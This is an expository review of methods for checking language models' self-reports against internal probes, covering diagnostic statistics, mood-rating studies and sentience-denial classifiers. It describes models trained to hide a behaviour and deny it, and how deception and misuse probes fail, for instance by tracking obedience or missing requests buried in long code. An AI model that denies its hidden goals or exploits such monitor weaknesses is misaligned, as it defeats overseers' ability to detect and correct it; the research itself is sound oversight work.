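# Validating Language Models' Self-Reports When the Internal Probes Also Err

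## Self-reports, probes and the state that neither shows directly

A self-report is a large language model's answer to a question about itself, such as whether it knows a fact, whether it has a hidden goal or how it would rate its mood. The answer is useful only if it matches the state of the model that it describes. Researchers can't observe this latent state directly, because the numbers inside the model carry no labels. They therefore train a probe, a small classifier that uses some of those numbers to predict whether the state is present, and compare its predictions with the self-reports.

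Suppose that a model denies being in some state but the probe marks the state as present. One of them is wrong, and the two outputs don't show which. Even when they agree, both can be wrong. Medical researchers face a similar problem, because they often have to judge a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) draws on 209 articles to review the methods for evaluating a test without a fully reliable standard.

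In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute built cases in which they had good evidence of the truth. They trained one model to treat every user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked for a French translation of a few sentences about a trip to the bakery, the model chose feminine word forms. When a user asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The model stated the belief openly in the reasoning it wrote before answering, so the researchers could label the denial as false.

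Cooney and colleagues made thirteen such models, covering seven hidden behaviours, and ran lie-detecting probes on them. One probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) of 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for. On the trained models it fell to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Another probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. In ordinary use there is no training record to consult, and often no readable reasoning. Cooney and colleagues also acknowledge a circularity. Establishing that a model holds a belief it denies already requires detecting a lie, so test cases of this kind exist only where some method of detection has worked.

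### How a linear probe works, and how it errs

When a model processes a text, it splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These numbers are the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out how to turn them into a classifier. Their probes at Google DeepMind look for requests for help with cyberattacks, but the recipe is the same for other targets. Researchers collect texts and label each one as positive or negative. They run the texts through the model and store the activations **x** from one layer, usually near the middle. Then they fit a list of weights **w**, one weight per activation, and a constant *b*, so that the score

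score = average over tokens of (**w** · **x**) + *b*

comes out high for the positive texts and low for the negative ones. Geometrically, **w** is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a text lies along it.

Some methods find a direction with less work. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) average the activations of ten texts that follow a rule, do the same for ten that break it, and subtract one average from the other. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image classifiers, and Azaria and Mitchell applied them to language models in 2023 to predict whether a statement is true.

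Someone has to set a threshold to turn a probe's score into a yes or a no. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimise a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. With different weights, the same direction would have had different error rates.

Some of a probe's errors are noise. The training labels may be wrong. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check a public lie-detection dataset, its judgments differed from 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. The random starting point of the fit also matters, though less. Kramár's team trained each type of probe from 100 starting points, and choosing the best one on validation data improved the final error score only slightly, far less than a better probe design did.

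A probe's threshold can be wrong even when its direction is good. One published deception probe had a reported detection rate of 96% on a role-playing dataset, at a threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate at 1%. Cooney's team repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across texts, whereas the written method called for one average score per text. When they set the threshold as described, detection fell to 73.2%. Sadhu and colleagues found that their direction still worked to some extent on kinds of text not used to fit it, but a threshold carried over from one domain to another produced so many false alarms that they advise setting a new one for each domain.

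A probe that tracks something which merely accompanies the state is a more awkward problem. Levinstein and Herrmann found that early truth probes failed on negated sentences, and Marks and Tegmark suggested that such probes had picked up features correlated with truth in the training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes for this problem. In one test, the prompt asked for a sum and told the model to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer then appeared in round brackets and the wrong answer in square ones. A probe for truth should have ignored the brackets. On Llama 3.3 70B, all the earlier probes but one ranked the wrong answers above the correct ones more often than not, which suggests that they tracked obedience to instructions. The exception was a probe whose scores were reversed on other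 tests too.

Better training data fixed much of this. When von Klinski's team added examples in which the model was told to answer falsely, their probe separated true from false answers perfectly on the same test. They still expect more correlates to turn up. On another model, one of the older probes passed all three of their tests for correlates almost perfectly, then failed badly when the model played a character with false beliefs. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned models, adds that deception probes often fire on harmless sarcasm, or on deceptive lines that the model has been told to recite or translate. Even a correct probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that located an artificial disturbance with 98.3% accuracy at a stage of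 training when the model's own answers were at chance.

Finally, a probe may work well on familiar text but fail on new kinds of text. The plain linear probe in Kramár's study missed 13.69% of short attack prompts and 99.13% of long ones, which hid the request in a very large amount of code. The probe's score is an average over tokens, so a few harmful sentences barely change it. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict which of a model's answers were unreliable. On a scale where 1 is an ideal ranking and 0 is chance, one of the most robust probes scored 0.63 on short answers of the kind it had trained on, but between 0.26 and 0.35 after training on a single other dataset or on a different task. Probes trained separately on each kind of text still performed well, so the activations still contained the information,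 but its relation to the correct answer had changed. However, *Legible Failures* (2026) reports a probe that kept its advantage over the model's own confidence on all six models tested when the vocabulary or the surrounding prose changed. That probe detects a narrower error, in which the model mixes up which item in a prompt belongs with which.

### Accuracy when the state is known

For a state that is either present or absent, prevalence (π) is the share of cases in which it is present. A measure's sensitivity (Se) is the share of those cases that it marks as positive, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of the remaining cases that it marks as negative. The introspective accuracy of yes-or-no self-reports is their sensitivity and specificity with respect to the latent state.

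The invented counts below show how the terms relate to each other. They assume a prompt set of 1,000 inputs on which researchers run both the self-report (T) and the probe (R).

| Self-report (T) | Probe (R) | State present | State absent | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| yes | no | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| no | yes | 64 | 76 | 140 |
| no | no | 16 | 684 | 700 |
| Total | | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

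The state is present in 200 of 1,000 prompts, a prevalence of 20%. The self-report is positive on 120 of the 200 prompts with the state and negative on 760 of the 800 without it, so its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 95%. The probe has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

Real self-reports can vary a good deal on these measures. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden habits, such as inventing citations, that nobody had trained into it. It reported having them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, so its specificity on these questions was about 80%. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

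In the invented counts, the self-report and the probe are conditionally independent, meaning that among prompts with the same true state, the chance that one is wrong does not depend on whether the other is wrong. When the state is present, the self-report misses it 40% of the time and the probe misses it 20% of the time. Both miss it on 16 of 200 prompts, or 8%, which is the product of the two rates. If both had missed it on 30 prompts, they would have had a shared error.

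A researcher sees only the column for all prompts, where the opening puzzle, a denial paired with a positive probe, occurs 140 times. The probe is right in 64 of these cases and the self-report in 76. Although the probe is much more sensitive than the self-report, trusting the probe in these cases would be wrong more often than right, because the state is rare and the probe's false positives come from the far larger group of prompts where the state is absent.

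The usual shortcut is to treat the probe as the reference standard and judge the self-report against it. This would be sound if the probe were what medical researchers call a gold standard, with sensitivity and specificity both at 100%. Here, the shortcut gives the self-report a sensitivity of 100 in 240, or 42%, when the true figure is 60%, and a specificity of 92% instead of 95%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues call this distortion reference standard bias. It makes the self-report look worse than it is, as long as the two measures' errors are independent and both measures do better than chance. Shared errors can have the opposite effect, because when both measures make the same mistake, the self-report is scored as correct.

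### Three numbers, five unknowns

One might hope to recover the hidden columns from the visible one, but there is too little in it. Its four counts must add up to the number of prompts, so only three of them are free. Expressed as shares of all prompts, they amount to three equations:

- both say yes: π·Se(T)·Se(R) + (1 − π)(1 − Sp(T))(1 − Sp(R)) = 0.10
- the self-report says yes: π·Se(T) + (1 − π)(1 − Sp(T)) = 0.16
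- the probe says yes: π·Se(R) + (1 − π)(1 − Sp(R)) = 0.24

The five unknowns are the prevalence of the state and the sensitivity and specificity of each measure. Many combinations of values therefore fit the same table. For example, if the probe is perfect, the state is present on 24% of prompts and the self-report misses more than half of those cases. If the self-report is perfect, the prevalence is 16% and the probe has a sensitivity of 62.5% and a specificity of 83%.

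The table also fits a continuous range of values between these extremes. If both measures do better than chance, the self-report can have any sensitivity from 42% to 100% combined with any specificity from 92% to 100%, and the prevalence can be anywhere from 9% to 38%. Running a million prompts would estimate the three shares more precisely but would not narrow these ranges. Statisticians call these quantities non-identifiable because no amount of this kind of data could determine their values.

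The analysis so far assumes conditional independence, meaning that the self-report and the probe err independently given whether the state is present. Dropping this assumption adds two unknowns, the tendency to err together when the state is present and the same tendency when it is absent. The state could then be absent from all 1,000 prompts. In that case the self-report would have 160 false positives and the probe 240, and they would coincide on 100 prompts, compared with about 38 if the errors were independent. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) addresses the medical version of this problem. It works out which sensitivities and specificities remain possible and shows that assumptions about the dependence between two tests can narrow that set.

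How plausible it is that the probe and the self-report err independently depends on why the probe errs. If some of its training examples were mislabelled, there is little reason to expect the self-report to be wrong on the same prompts. If the probe tracks obedience, however, both may be wrong together, because obedience also affects how a model describes itself. For example, an instruction to play a cheerful character could raise both the probe's score and the self-reported mood, regardless of the latent state.

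Outside information can make up the shortfall. If earlier work has established the probe's sensitivity and specificity, only three unknowns remain, and under independence the three equations determine them. Writing *f* for the probe's false positive rate, 1 − Sp(R), the solution for the self-report's sensitivity is

Se(T) = (0.10 − 0.16*f*) / (0.24 − *f*).

With the true value, *f* = 0.10, this gives the correct 60%. With *f* = 0.15, it gives 84%, so an error of five percentage points about the probe becomes an error of 24 points about the self-report. Probe error rates change by much more than five points on new kinds of text, so rates measured on one prompt set are a weak basis for correcting results on another. Latent class models don't need error rates from another prompt set, because they estimate the rates for all the measures together from their pattern of agreement, but they do need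 further data or assumptions.

### Grounding and privileged access

Even a self-report with perfect sensitivity and specificity might not count as introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria, which *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has since adopted. The first, accuracy, requires the description to be correct. Grounding requires the description to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Lindsey gives the example of a model that accurately describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models. This report is ungrounded because the model learned to say it in training and has not examined its own structure.

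The remaining criteria concern how the state leads to the report. Internality requires the state to influence the report through processes inside the model, which excludes a model that rereads its own odd answers and infers that something must be wrong with it. Metacognitive representation requires the model to register that it is in the state before or while it reports it. A model strongly pushed towards the word "love" might complete "I am thinking about" with that word without recognising anything about itself. Lindsey tests grounding by planting concepts in a model's activations, but concedes that the experiments give only indirect evidence about metacognitive representation.

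Grounding does not guarantee accuracy either. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that steering a model's internal states moved its numerical self-ratings in the expected direction, but a rating was often more strongly associated with the probe for another concept than with the probe for its own.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) dispute Comşa and Shanahan's proposal that any accurate description of an internal state counts as introspection if the state helped to cause it. Song's team give the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, and the fever caused the answer, but nobody would call this introspection. Under the team's definition, introspection must be more reliable than any process that an outsider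 without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

Their experiments use a setting also called temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. They asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second study, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence, and neither kind of judgment was better than chance.

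A probe is a kind of outsider that takes little compute to run. If it is more accurate than the self-report, that counts against privileged access on this definition, although one could object that a probe fitted to labelled examples has special knowledge. The comparison also requires knowing how often the probe is right. Statistical methods for two imperfect measures address this by estimating sensitivity and specificity. Because these methods estimate only accuracy, they cannot distinguish a model that inspects itself from one that has learned what to answer.

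## Ratings of mood compared with probes in eight open models

Mood is a matter of degree, so a self-report of mood is usually a number, and its introspective accuracy is measured by its correlation with the latent state. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked open models to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were during ordinary conversations. They compared each rating with a probe for the same quality.

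The first version of the paper mainly covered one model, LLaMA 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and found rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 between ratings and probe scores. Martorell and Bianchi concluded that self-reports were a workable way to track a model's state. In October 2026 they revised the paper under the title *Don't Ask*. *Don't Ask* covers eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, with 100 ten-turn conversations for each. For the same 3-billion-parameter model, a rise of one standard deviation in the probe score before the question was now associated with a rise of only 0.01 to 0.06 standard deviations in the rating. The conversations, probes and statistical analysis all changed between versions, so it is hard to tell which change caused the drop.

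When Martorell and Bianchi took the model's most likely digit as its rating, they got nearly the same number at every turn. They therefore averaged all ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. A model that assigns 60% to "7" and 40% to "8" has a rating of 7.4, even though it would normally print 7.

### Building and checking the probes

To build a probe for happiness, the researchers had each model answer 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, under two system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), one telling it to be sad and the other telling it to be happy. The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations of the two sets of answers. They did the same for boredom and interest, distraction and focus, and planning and impulsiveness, with 24 questions each. Then they scored 20 new texts for each opposing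 state and kept the layer that best separated the two groups. The group averages at that layer were between 1.5 and 6.3 standard deviations apart, which the researchers call optimistic because they used the same texts to choose the layer.

They ran two further checks. One used steering, which adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model writes. For 20 user messages per model, they steered one response towards each pole and asked another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which sounded happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive. The judge picked the intended response in 63% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and the mood. Stronger steering made its choices more accurate in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and mood.

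The other check told the models which mood to express. At 100 points in each model's conversations, the researchers added a sentence such as "Please respond in the happiest way possible", collected the response, deleted the added sentence and ran the probe on the remaining text. Responses requested for the high end of a scale scored above those requested for the low end in all 32 combinations, and the difference was significant in 31. The median gap, measured in standard deviations of the ordinary scores, ranged from 2.0 for impulsivity to 6.7 for focus.

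### Before and after the question

The researchers asked each rating question in a copy of the conversation, so that no question could influence later turns. They read the probe over the model's last response before the question, at the token that opens its answer, and at the token that opens the next response in the original conversation, which did not contain the rating question.

Before the question, 13 of the 32 combinations showed a significant positive association between rating and probe. In those 13, the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. After the question, 19 combinations showed such an association, and the probe explained an average of 13.6%. Selecting combinations by significance inflates both averages, which fall to 1.0% and 8.4% across all 32. Before the question, the association was hardly stronger in larger models than in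 smaller ones, contrary to what the first version had suggested.

These figures exclude the gradual change in both measures over a conversation. From the first turn to the tenth, the average ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the matching probe scores fell. With that trend included, 11 of the 32 associations are significantly negative and only 7 are significantly positive.

Asking a model about its mood also shifted the probe's score, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the next response in the undisturbed conversation. On average, the shift was towards sadness, boredom, distraction and impulsiveness. Five other rating questions, including ones about length and formality, produced median shifts of at least 2.8 standard deviations in the same average directions. The probes' training may explain part of this. The interest probe, which had the largest average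 shift at 5.3 standard deviations, may be registering brevity as boredom, because the prompt for boredom told the model to keep its responses minimal and the rating questions asked for a single digit.

The scores shifted by different amounts, which changed the order of the conversations and weakened the correlation with the rating. A uniform shift would have left that correlation intact. Readings at the openings of two successive ordinary responses correlated at 0.41 to 0.58 on average, depending on the mood, but the reading after the mood question correlated with the next ordinary one at 0.17 or less. Some trace of the earlier conversation survived, since the link between the rating and the reading after the mood question grew stronger as conversations went on. Martorell and Bianchi compare the effect to one in people, where reporting an emotion can change the body's response to it. Asking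 the model how it had felt while writing its last response did not solve the problem, as it raised the rating's association with the earlier reading by 0.05 at most.

To test whether the link is causal, the researchers steered along a probe's direction throughout the conversation, including the question and answer. The matching rating moved as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations and the wrong way in two. Switching between opposite settings of equal strength changed the happiness rating by 2.1 points on average and the other ratings by about one. Any large enough push might disturb a rating, so the researchers also steered two of the models along 20 random directions at the same strength. The probe's direction had a bigger effect than any of the 20 for three of the four moods in the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, but for only one mood in the 1-billion-parameter version.

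The most informative experiment varied when the steering took place. In the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, steering everything before the question left three of the four ratings almost unchanged, even though it shifted the probe score on the last response by 9 to 16 times its usual standard deviation. The fourth rating, focus, showed 29% of the full effect. Steering from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the full effect. In Lindsey's terms, this model's ratings are grounded mostly in what happens while it answers, and very little in the state left by the earlier conversation.

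### What a weak correlation can mean

Taken at face value, a figure of 2.0% suggests that the models have almost no access to their moods. It could equally arise from accurate ratings and poor probes. Charles Spearman worked out the general relationship in 1904, and psychologists call it attenuation, because measurement error shrinks a correlation:

corr(T, R) = corr(S_T, S_R) × corr(T, S_T) × corr(R, S_R)

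Here T is the rating, R is the probe score, S_T is the internal state the rating expresses, and S_R is the state the probe is meant to read. The observed correlation equals the correlation between the two states multiplied by each measure's correlation with its own state. This holds if each measure is a multiple of its state plus an error, and the errors are unrelated to each other and to the states. The measures then vary together only because the states do, and the errors widen the spread of the scores without adding to their covariance.

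The observed correlation is about 0.14, the square root of 2.0%. Suppose that the rating contains no error, and that what it expresses has a true correlation of 0.7 with the state the probe is meant to read. The probe's own correlation with that state must then be 0.14 / 0.7, or 0.20, so it shares only about 4% of its variance with the state. If the probe instead shared half its variance with the state, the rating's introspective accuracy would be 0.2.

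| Introspective accuracy of the rating | Probe variance shared with the state, given 2.0% explained before the question | The same, given 13.6% explained after the question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.5% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 4% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 22% | impossible |
| 0.2 | 50% | impossible |

Every row with a possible value fits the published figure equally well. This is the graded version of the problem with the yes-or-no table, with one equation for two unknowns. A third measure could supply the missing equations, as biomarkers do for self-reported diet. The calculation is also rough, since 2.0% is an average over 13 combinations. The average over all 32 is 1.0%, and if the rating's accuracy were 0.7, the probe would then share only 2% of its variance with the state.

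A correlation can also be low because the state barely changed. If a model's mood stays nearly constant while it discusses meal planning, most of the variation within that conversation will be noise, even if the measures are good. Martorell and Bianchi partly guarded against this by writing 40 of their topics to bring out one pole or the other. They also compared different conversations at the same turn, where moods can differ more, and still found average correlations of only 0.08 to 0.13 between the rating and the probe reading from before the question.

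The formula requires the probe's correlation with the state, which nobody can observe, and the probe's repeatability is not a valid substitute. Repeated readings of a fixed text are always identical because the calculation is deterministic. Agreement between readings at different moments is more informative, but it reflects everything stable that the probe responds to. Suppose that 4% of a probe's variance comes from the state, 46% from a tone of writing unrelated to the state, and 50% from noise. If both the state and the tone persist from one turn to the next, successive readings will correlate at 0.50. If the rating's true accuracy is 0.7, a researcher who assumes that half the probe's variance reflects the state will estimate it at 0.2. The correlations of 0.41 to 0.58 between successive responses also don't show how much of the variance comes from the state, because a conversation's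 topic and style carry over from turn to turn as well.

### Four moods and two methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to examine validity without a perfect reference standard. Researchers measure several traits by at least two methods and correlate every measure with every other, producing a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Different measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree better than measures of different traits do (discriminant validity). If scores for different traits correlate merely because they come from the same questionnaire, they partly reflect the questionnaire itself.

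Martorell and Bianchi's data fit this design, with four moods as the traits and ratings and probes as the methods. Convergence is weak even after the question, when agreement is highest. The median association between a rating and its own probe is then 0.11 standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of probe score, while the median size of its association with a probe for a different mood is 0.13. The rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in 9 of the 32 combinations of model and mood, and about 8 would be expected if the probes were randomly reassigned to the moods. In the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the happiness probe and 0.03 with the focus probe.

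In a finer test, ratings matched their own moods' probes slightly better than they matched shuffled probes. On average, a rating's association with its own probe was 0.08 below its association with the strongest other probe, compared with 0.15 below when the probes were shuffled. Similarity between the probes explained little of the confusion between moods. The similarity of their directions explained 3% of the variation in ratings' associations with other moods' probes, and the correlation of their scores explained 11%.

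Campbell and Fiske also compared how traits relate to one another under each method. If happy models tend to be focused, both the ratings and the probes should show it. The correlations below are averages over the eight models.

| Pair of moods | Ratings | Probes before the question | Probes after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| happiness and interest | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| happiness and focus | 0.42 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
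| happiness and impulsivity | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| interest and focus | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| interest and impulsivity | 0.11 | −0.53 | −0.17 |
| focus and impulsivity | −0.03 | −0.27 | −0.14 |

Happiness and interest rise and fall together under both methods, but the methods agree less well on the other pairs. Ratings of happiness, interest and focus are more strongly correlated with one another than the probe readings are, much as a person filling in a questionnaire may rate themselves highly on every desirable quality. This shared tendency is weaker in larger models. In the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA, impulsivity and focus ratings have a correlation of −0.46, which is in the expected direction.

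A matrix of this kind can't show whether the ratings or the probes are at fault. The probes do seem to distinguish four different things. In 23 of the 32 combinations of model and probe, the probe's reading at the opening of a response correlated more strongly with its own reading over the rest of that response than with any other probe's. This makes it more likely that the ratings are responsible for much of the failure to separate the four, although it doesn't establish that the four things are moods.

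The ratings also don't clearly separate the model's mood from the user's. Martorell and Bianchi asked the models to rate the assistant's mood in the third person, and to rate the user's mood. The self-ratings followed the assistant ratings somewhat more closely for happiness, interest and impulsivity, but followed the user ratings more closely for focus. Much of a self-rating may therefore be an assessment of how the conversation is going. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found something similar for behaviour. When models predicted their own behaviour from an abstract description of a situation, the correlation between their direct self-reports and what they did was only 0.04. The correlation was 0.16 when the same kind of question was about a generic subject, which suggests that whatever information the models had was about AI assistants in general.

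### Expressed mood and the timing of the reading

Martorell and Bianchi defend their probes with the two validation checks. Steering with the probes changes how a response sounds, and the probes can recognise a requested mood in the middle of a conversation. These results rule out the simplest objection, that the directions are arbitrary. But both checks concern the mood of the text, and the researchers accept that the probes may be reading expressed affect. In the prompt for sadness, they even told the model that the sadness "should show mostly in phrasing and cadence". A model could write gloomily without being in the state that a rating of its happiness is supposed to describe, if there is such a state.

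The first version of the paper argued that even if a probe mixes mood with style or persona, a report that follows the probe and responds to steering along it is still introspective in the paper's operational sense, because it depends on a particular internal variable. That argument worked when the ratings followed the probes closely, but they now only weakly follow the probe readings from before the question. Since the probes may mix mood with other things, a rating that does not reflect the tone of the last response may still be an accurate report of something else.

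The checks also used extreme moods. Telling a model to respond in the happiest way possible moves the probe reading by several standard deviations, whereas the ordinary variation that the ratings were supposed to follow is, by definition, about one. Medical researchers call the equivalent problem spectrum bias. A test that separates severely ill patients from healthy volunteers often does worse among people with mild and ambiguous symptoms, the people a doctor needs it for. The instructed-mood check makes it unlikely that the probes are entirely insensitive to expressed mood, but it gives little idea of how well they rank two ordinary replies about sleep or job interviews.

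Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge a further weakness in the reading taken after the question. It comes from the same forward pass, the single run of calculations through the model's layers, that produces the rating. By the middle layers the model may already be computing which digit to give, and a probe for happiness could respond to that digit as well as to the state it is meant to describe. The rating and the probe would then share an error, and the attenuation formula would need an extra term for the covariance between errors. In that case, some of the 13.6% would be agreement between two stages of one calculation.

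In one control, they correlated the mood rating with the probe reading taken after a question about length or formality, at the same turn of the same conversation. For happiness, the association fell from 0.33 to 0.07 or less. They conclude that each rating reflects the state produced by its own question. The drop fits that conclusion, but it would also be expected if the probe were picking up preparation for the answer, since a question about length leads to a different answer. The steering results don't distinguish between these explanations either, because most of the effect came from steering while the model was reading the question and starting its reply.

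### Sentiment ratings in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic has made a similar comparison on a far more capable model. For the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model that differ in their safeguards, another Claude model interviewed Mythos 5 about its circumstances. It conducted about 40 interviews for each of 41 opening questions, on subjects such as consciousness and the retirement of models. Where a question touched on something potentially negative, the interviewer asked for an overall rating from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). The average rating was 4.51, slightly above neutral.

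The company then read 57 emotion probes at the token that opens the turn in which the model gave its rating. The "refreshed" probe had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the rating, and the "exasperated" probe had a correlation of −0.37. Squared, these are about 16% and 14%, close to what Martorell and Bianchi found after the question. Both are among the largest of 57 correlations, so chance probably inflates them a little. Researchers at Anthropic read the transcripts where ratings and probes disagreed most and found no clear case of a model suppressing an internal state, but they say they would need to better understand how ratings and probes are related before concluding this with confidence.

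The same timing problem applies here. Anthropic often reads its probes at this token because earlier work found that the emotions active there predict those in the coming response. Because readings there help predict what the model will say, they are a poor independent check on whether its answer is true. Anthropic also warns that the probes respond to the surface meaning of the text. An interview about abusive users contains more unpleasant language than one about interesting work, and the language alone could lower both the mood rating and the probe scores for pleasant emotions. The comparison also provides little discriminant test, because the model gave only one kind of rating. Pleasant emotions correlate positively with that rating and unpleasant ones negatively, but a single contrast between good and bad would produce the same pattern.

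How the question was asked also affected the results. When the researchers added an opening line saying that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, the emotion probe readings became more positive. Average ratings differed by 0.85 points between interviewers told to lead the model in a positive direction and those told to lead it in a negative one. The difference between Mythos 5 and the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 is only 0.13. The answers are otherwise very stable. Anthropic has since reported that self-rated sentiment in the later Mythos 5.1 is in line with other recent models.

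Mythos 5's outputs repeatedly included requests that the company verify its self-reports against its internal states. The interviews would allow a stricter comparison than the one across all topics. Each question has about 40 interviews, so one could correlate ratings with probe readings among interviews that began with the same question, which would remove much of the influence of the subject matter. One could also read the probes before the request for a rating.

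## Denials of sentience checked with truth classifiers

Language models usually say no when asked whether they are conscious. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) investigated whether models believe this answer. They asked seven open models questions about sentience, then used classifiers trained on the models' activations to look for beliefs that contradicted the answers. They found no clear evidence of such beliefs.

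The latent state here is whether the model believes the true answer to a question is yes. This is different from whether the model is sentient, which nobody can observe from outside, because a model could deny being sentient, believe its denial and still be wrong. The self-report and the classifier's output are both yes or no, so introspective accuracy is again measured by sensitivity and specificity.

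Kaiser and Enderby tested their classifiers on questions with known answers, which the mood studies did not do. The results indicate how often the classifiers err. Given those error rates, two formulas from medical statistics recover the self-report's sensitivity and specificity. Using the formulas here means assuming that a classifier errs as often on questions about the model itself as on the factual questions used to test it.

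### Training on settled questions

The main set contained 51 questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" Each had a version about the model, one about large language models in general and one about humans, and each version had a negated counterpart. Another 82 questions were about emotions and 63 were about the senses. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families and had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

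To train the classifiers, Kaiser and Enderby assembled questions of the same form with undisputed answers, such as whether humans can get bruises (yes) and whether language models can secrete digital pheromones (no). They dropped any question on which a model gave the correct answer a probability below 50%, since the model might not have learned the answer. The remaining questions give a model no reason to answer against its beliefs, so a classifier could score well just by predicting the model's answer. To prevent this, the researchers added two copies of each question, one with an instruction always to answer yes and the other always to answer no. A model that follows the first instruction will answer yes to the pheromone question, but the training label is still no.

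All three classifiers used the activations at the last token of the question, before the model answered. Logistic regression fits the weights of a linear probe. The mass-mean probe uses a difference between averages, as the mood probes did. TTPD fits one direction for truth and another for negation, because affirmative and negated sentences can form separate clusters. On the 20% of questions held out from training, logistic regression was almost perfectly accurate, while the other two reached about 90%. These figures are slightly optimistic because, as with the mood probes, the layer was chosen using the same questions.

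Kaiser and Enderby also used the instructions to always answer yes or always answer no to test the classifiers on the sentience questions. When told to say yes, Qwen3-32B claimed to be conscious nearly every time. Logistic regression still put the average probability that the model took these claims to be true below 0.35. The mass-mean probe's average rose with the output, from about 0.15 to 0.77, and TTPD was similarly unstable. Kaiser and Enderby therefore relied on logistic regression. The training data for all three classifiers included the same instructions, so the test doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of pressure.

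A more demanding check used topics such as fraud and cybersecurity, on which models are likely to answer deceptively. The researchers selected questions to which a model answered no about itself but yes about language models in general. The classifier's output diverged strongly from the model's answers to these questions. This is better evidence for the classifier than its accuracy on facts, because the denials concerned the model itself and the prompt did not instruct the model to give them. However, the evidence that the denials were false was the model's own answer about language models in general.

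### What the classifier found

The table shows the average probability of a yes on the 51 general questions, first from the model's own answers and then from logistic regression.

| Model | Measure | Humans | Language models in general | The model itself | The model itself, negated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | answer | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| | classifier | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
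| Llama 3.1 70B | answer | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| | classifier | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | answer | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| | classifier | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The models answer that humans are sentient and that they themselves are not, and the classifier's outputs mostly match these answers. On questions about emotions, the probability of a yes is 0.03 or less in both the models' answers and the classifier's outputs.

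On the non-visual questions about the senses, GPT-OSS-20B claimed senses such as hearing and touch 71% of the time, and the classifier's figure was also 71%, though the model has no such senses. Its written reasoning, like that of Qwen3-32B, suggests that it often took "you" to mean people. When Kaiser and Enderby asked Qwen whether it could hear rhythm in music, it reasoned about human hearing, and both the answer and the classifier gave yes a probability of 1.00. The classifier may have been right about what the model believed, but that belief was about people. As claims about the model, both results were wrong, so their agreement does not confirm the self-report.

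The negated questions are a rough check on the classifier. If a model has a settled view on whether it is conscious, the probability of a yes to "you are conscious" and the probability of a yes to "you are not conscious" should add up to 1. For Qwen they add up to 0.74, so the classifier must have given contradictory verdicts on at least about a quarter of the pairs. One verdict in each contradictory pair is wrong, so its error rate on these questions was at least about 13%, against almost none on the held-out facts. The negated wording may be more to blame than the subject, since Llama's two figures add up to 1.08 for questions about itself and 1.19 for questions about humans. Kaiser and Enderby also found that Qwen's reasoning sometimes lost track of double negatives. Alternatively, the model may have no settled view, in which case there is no single latent state for the classifier to identify.

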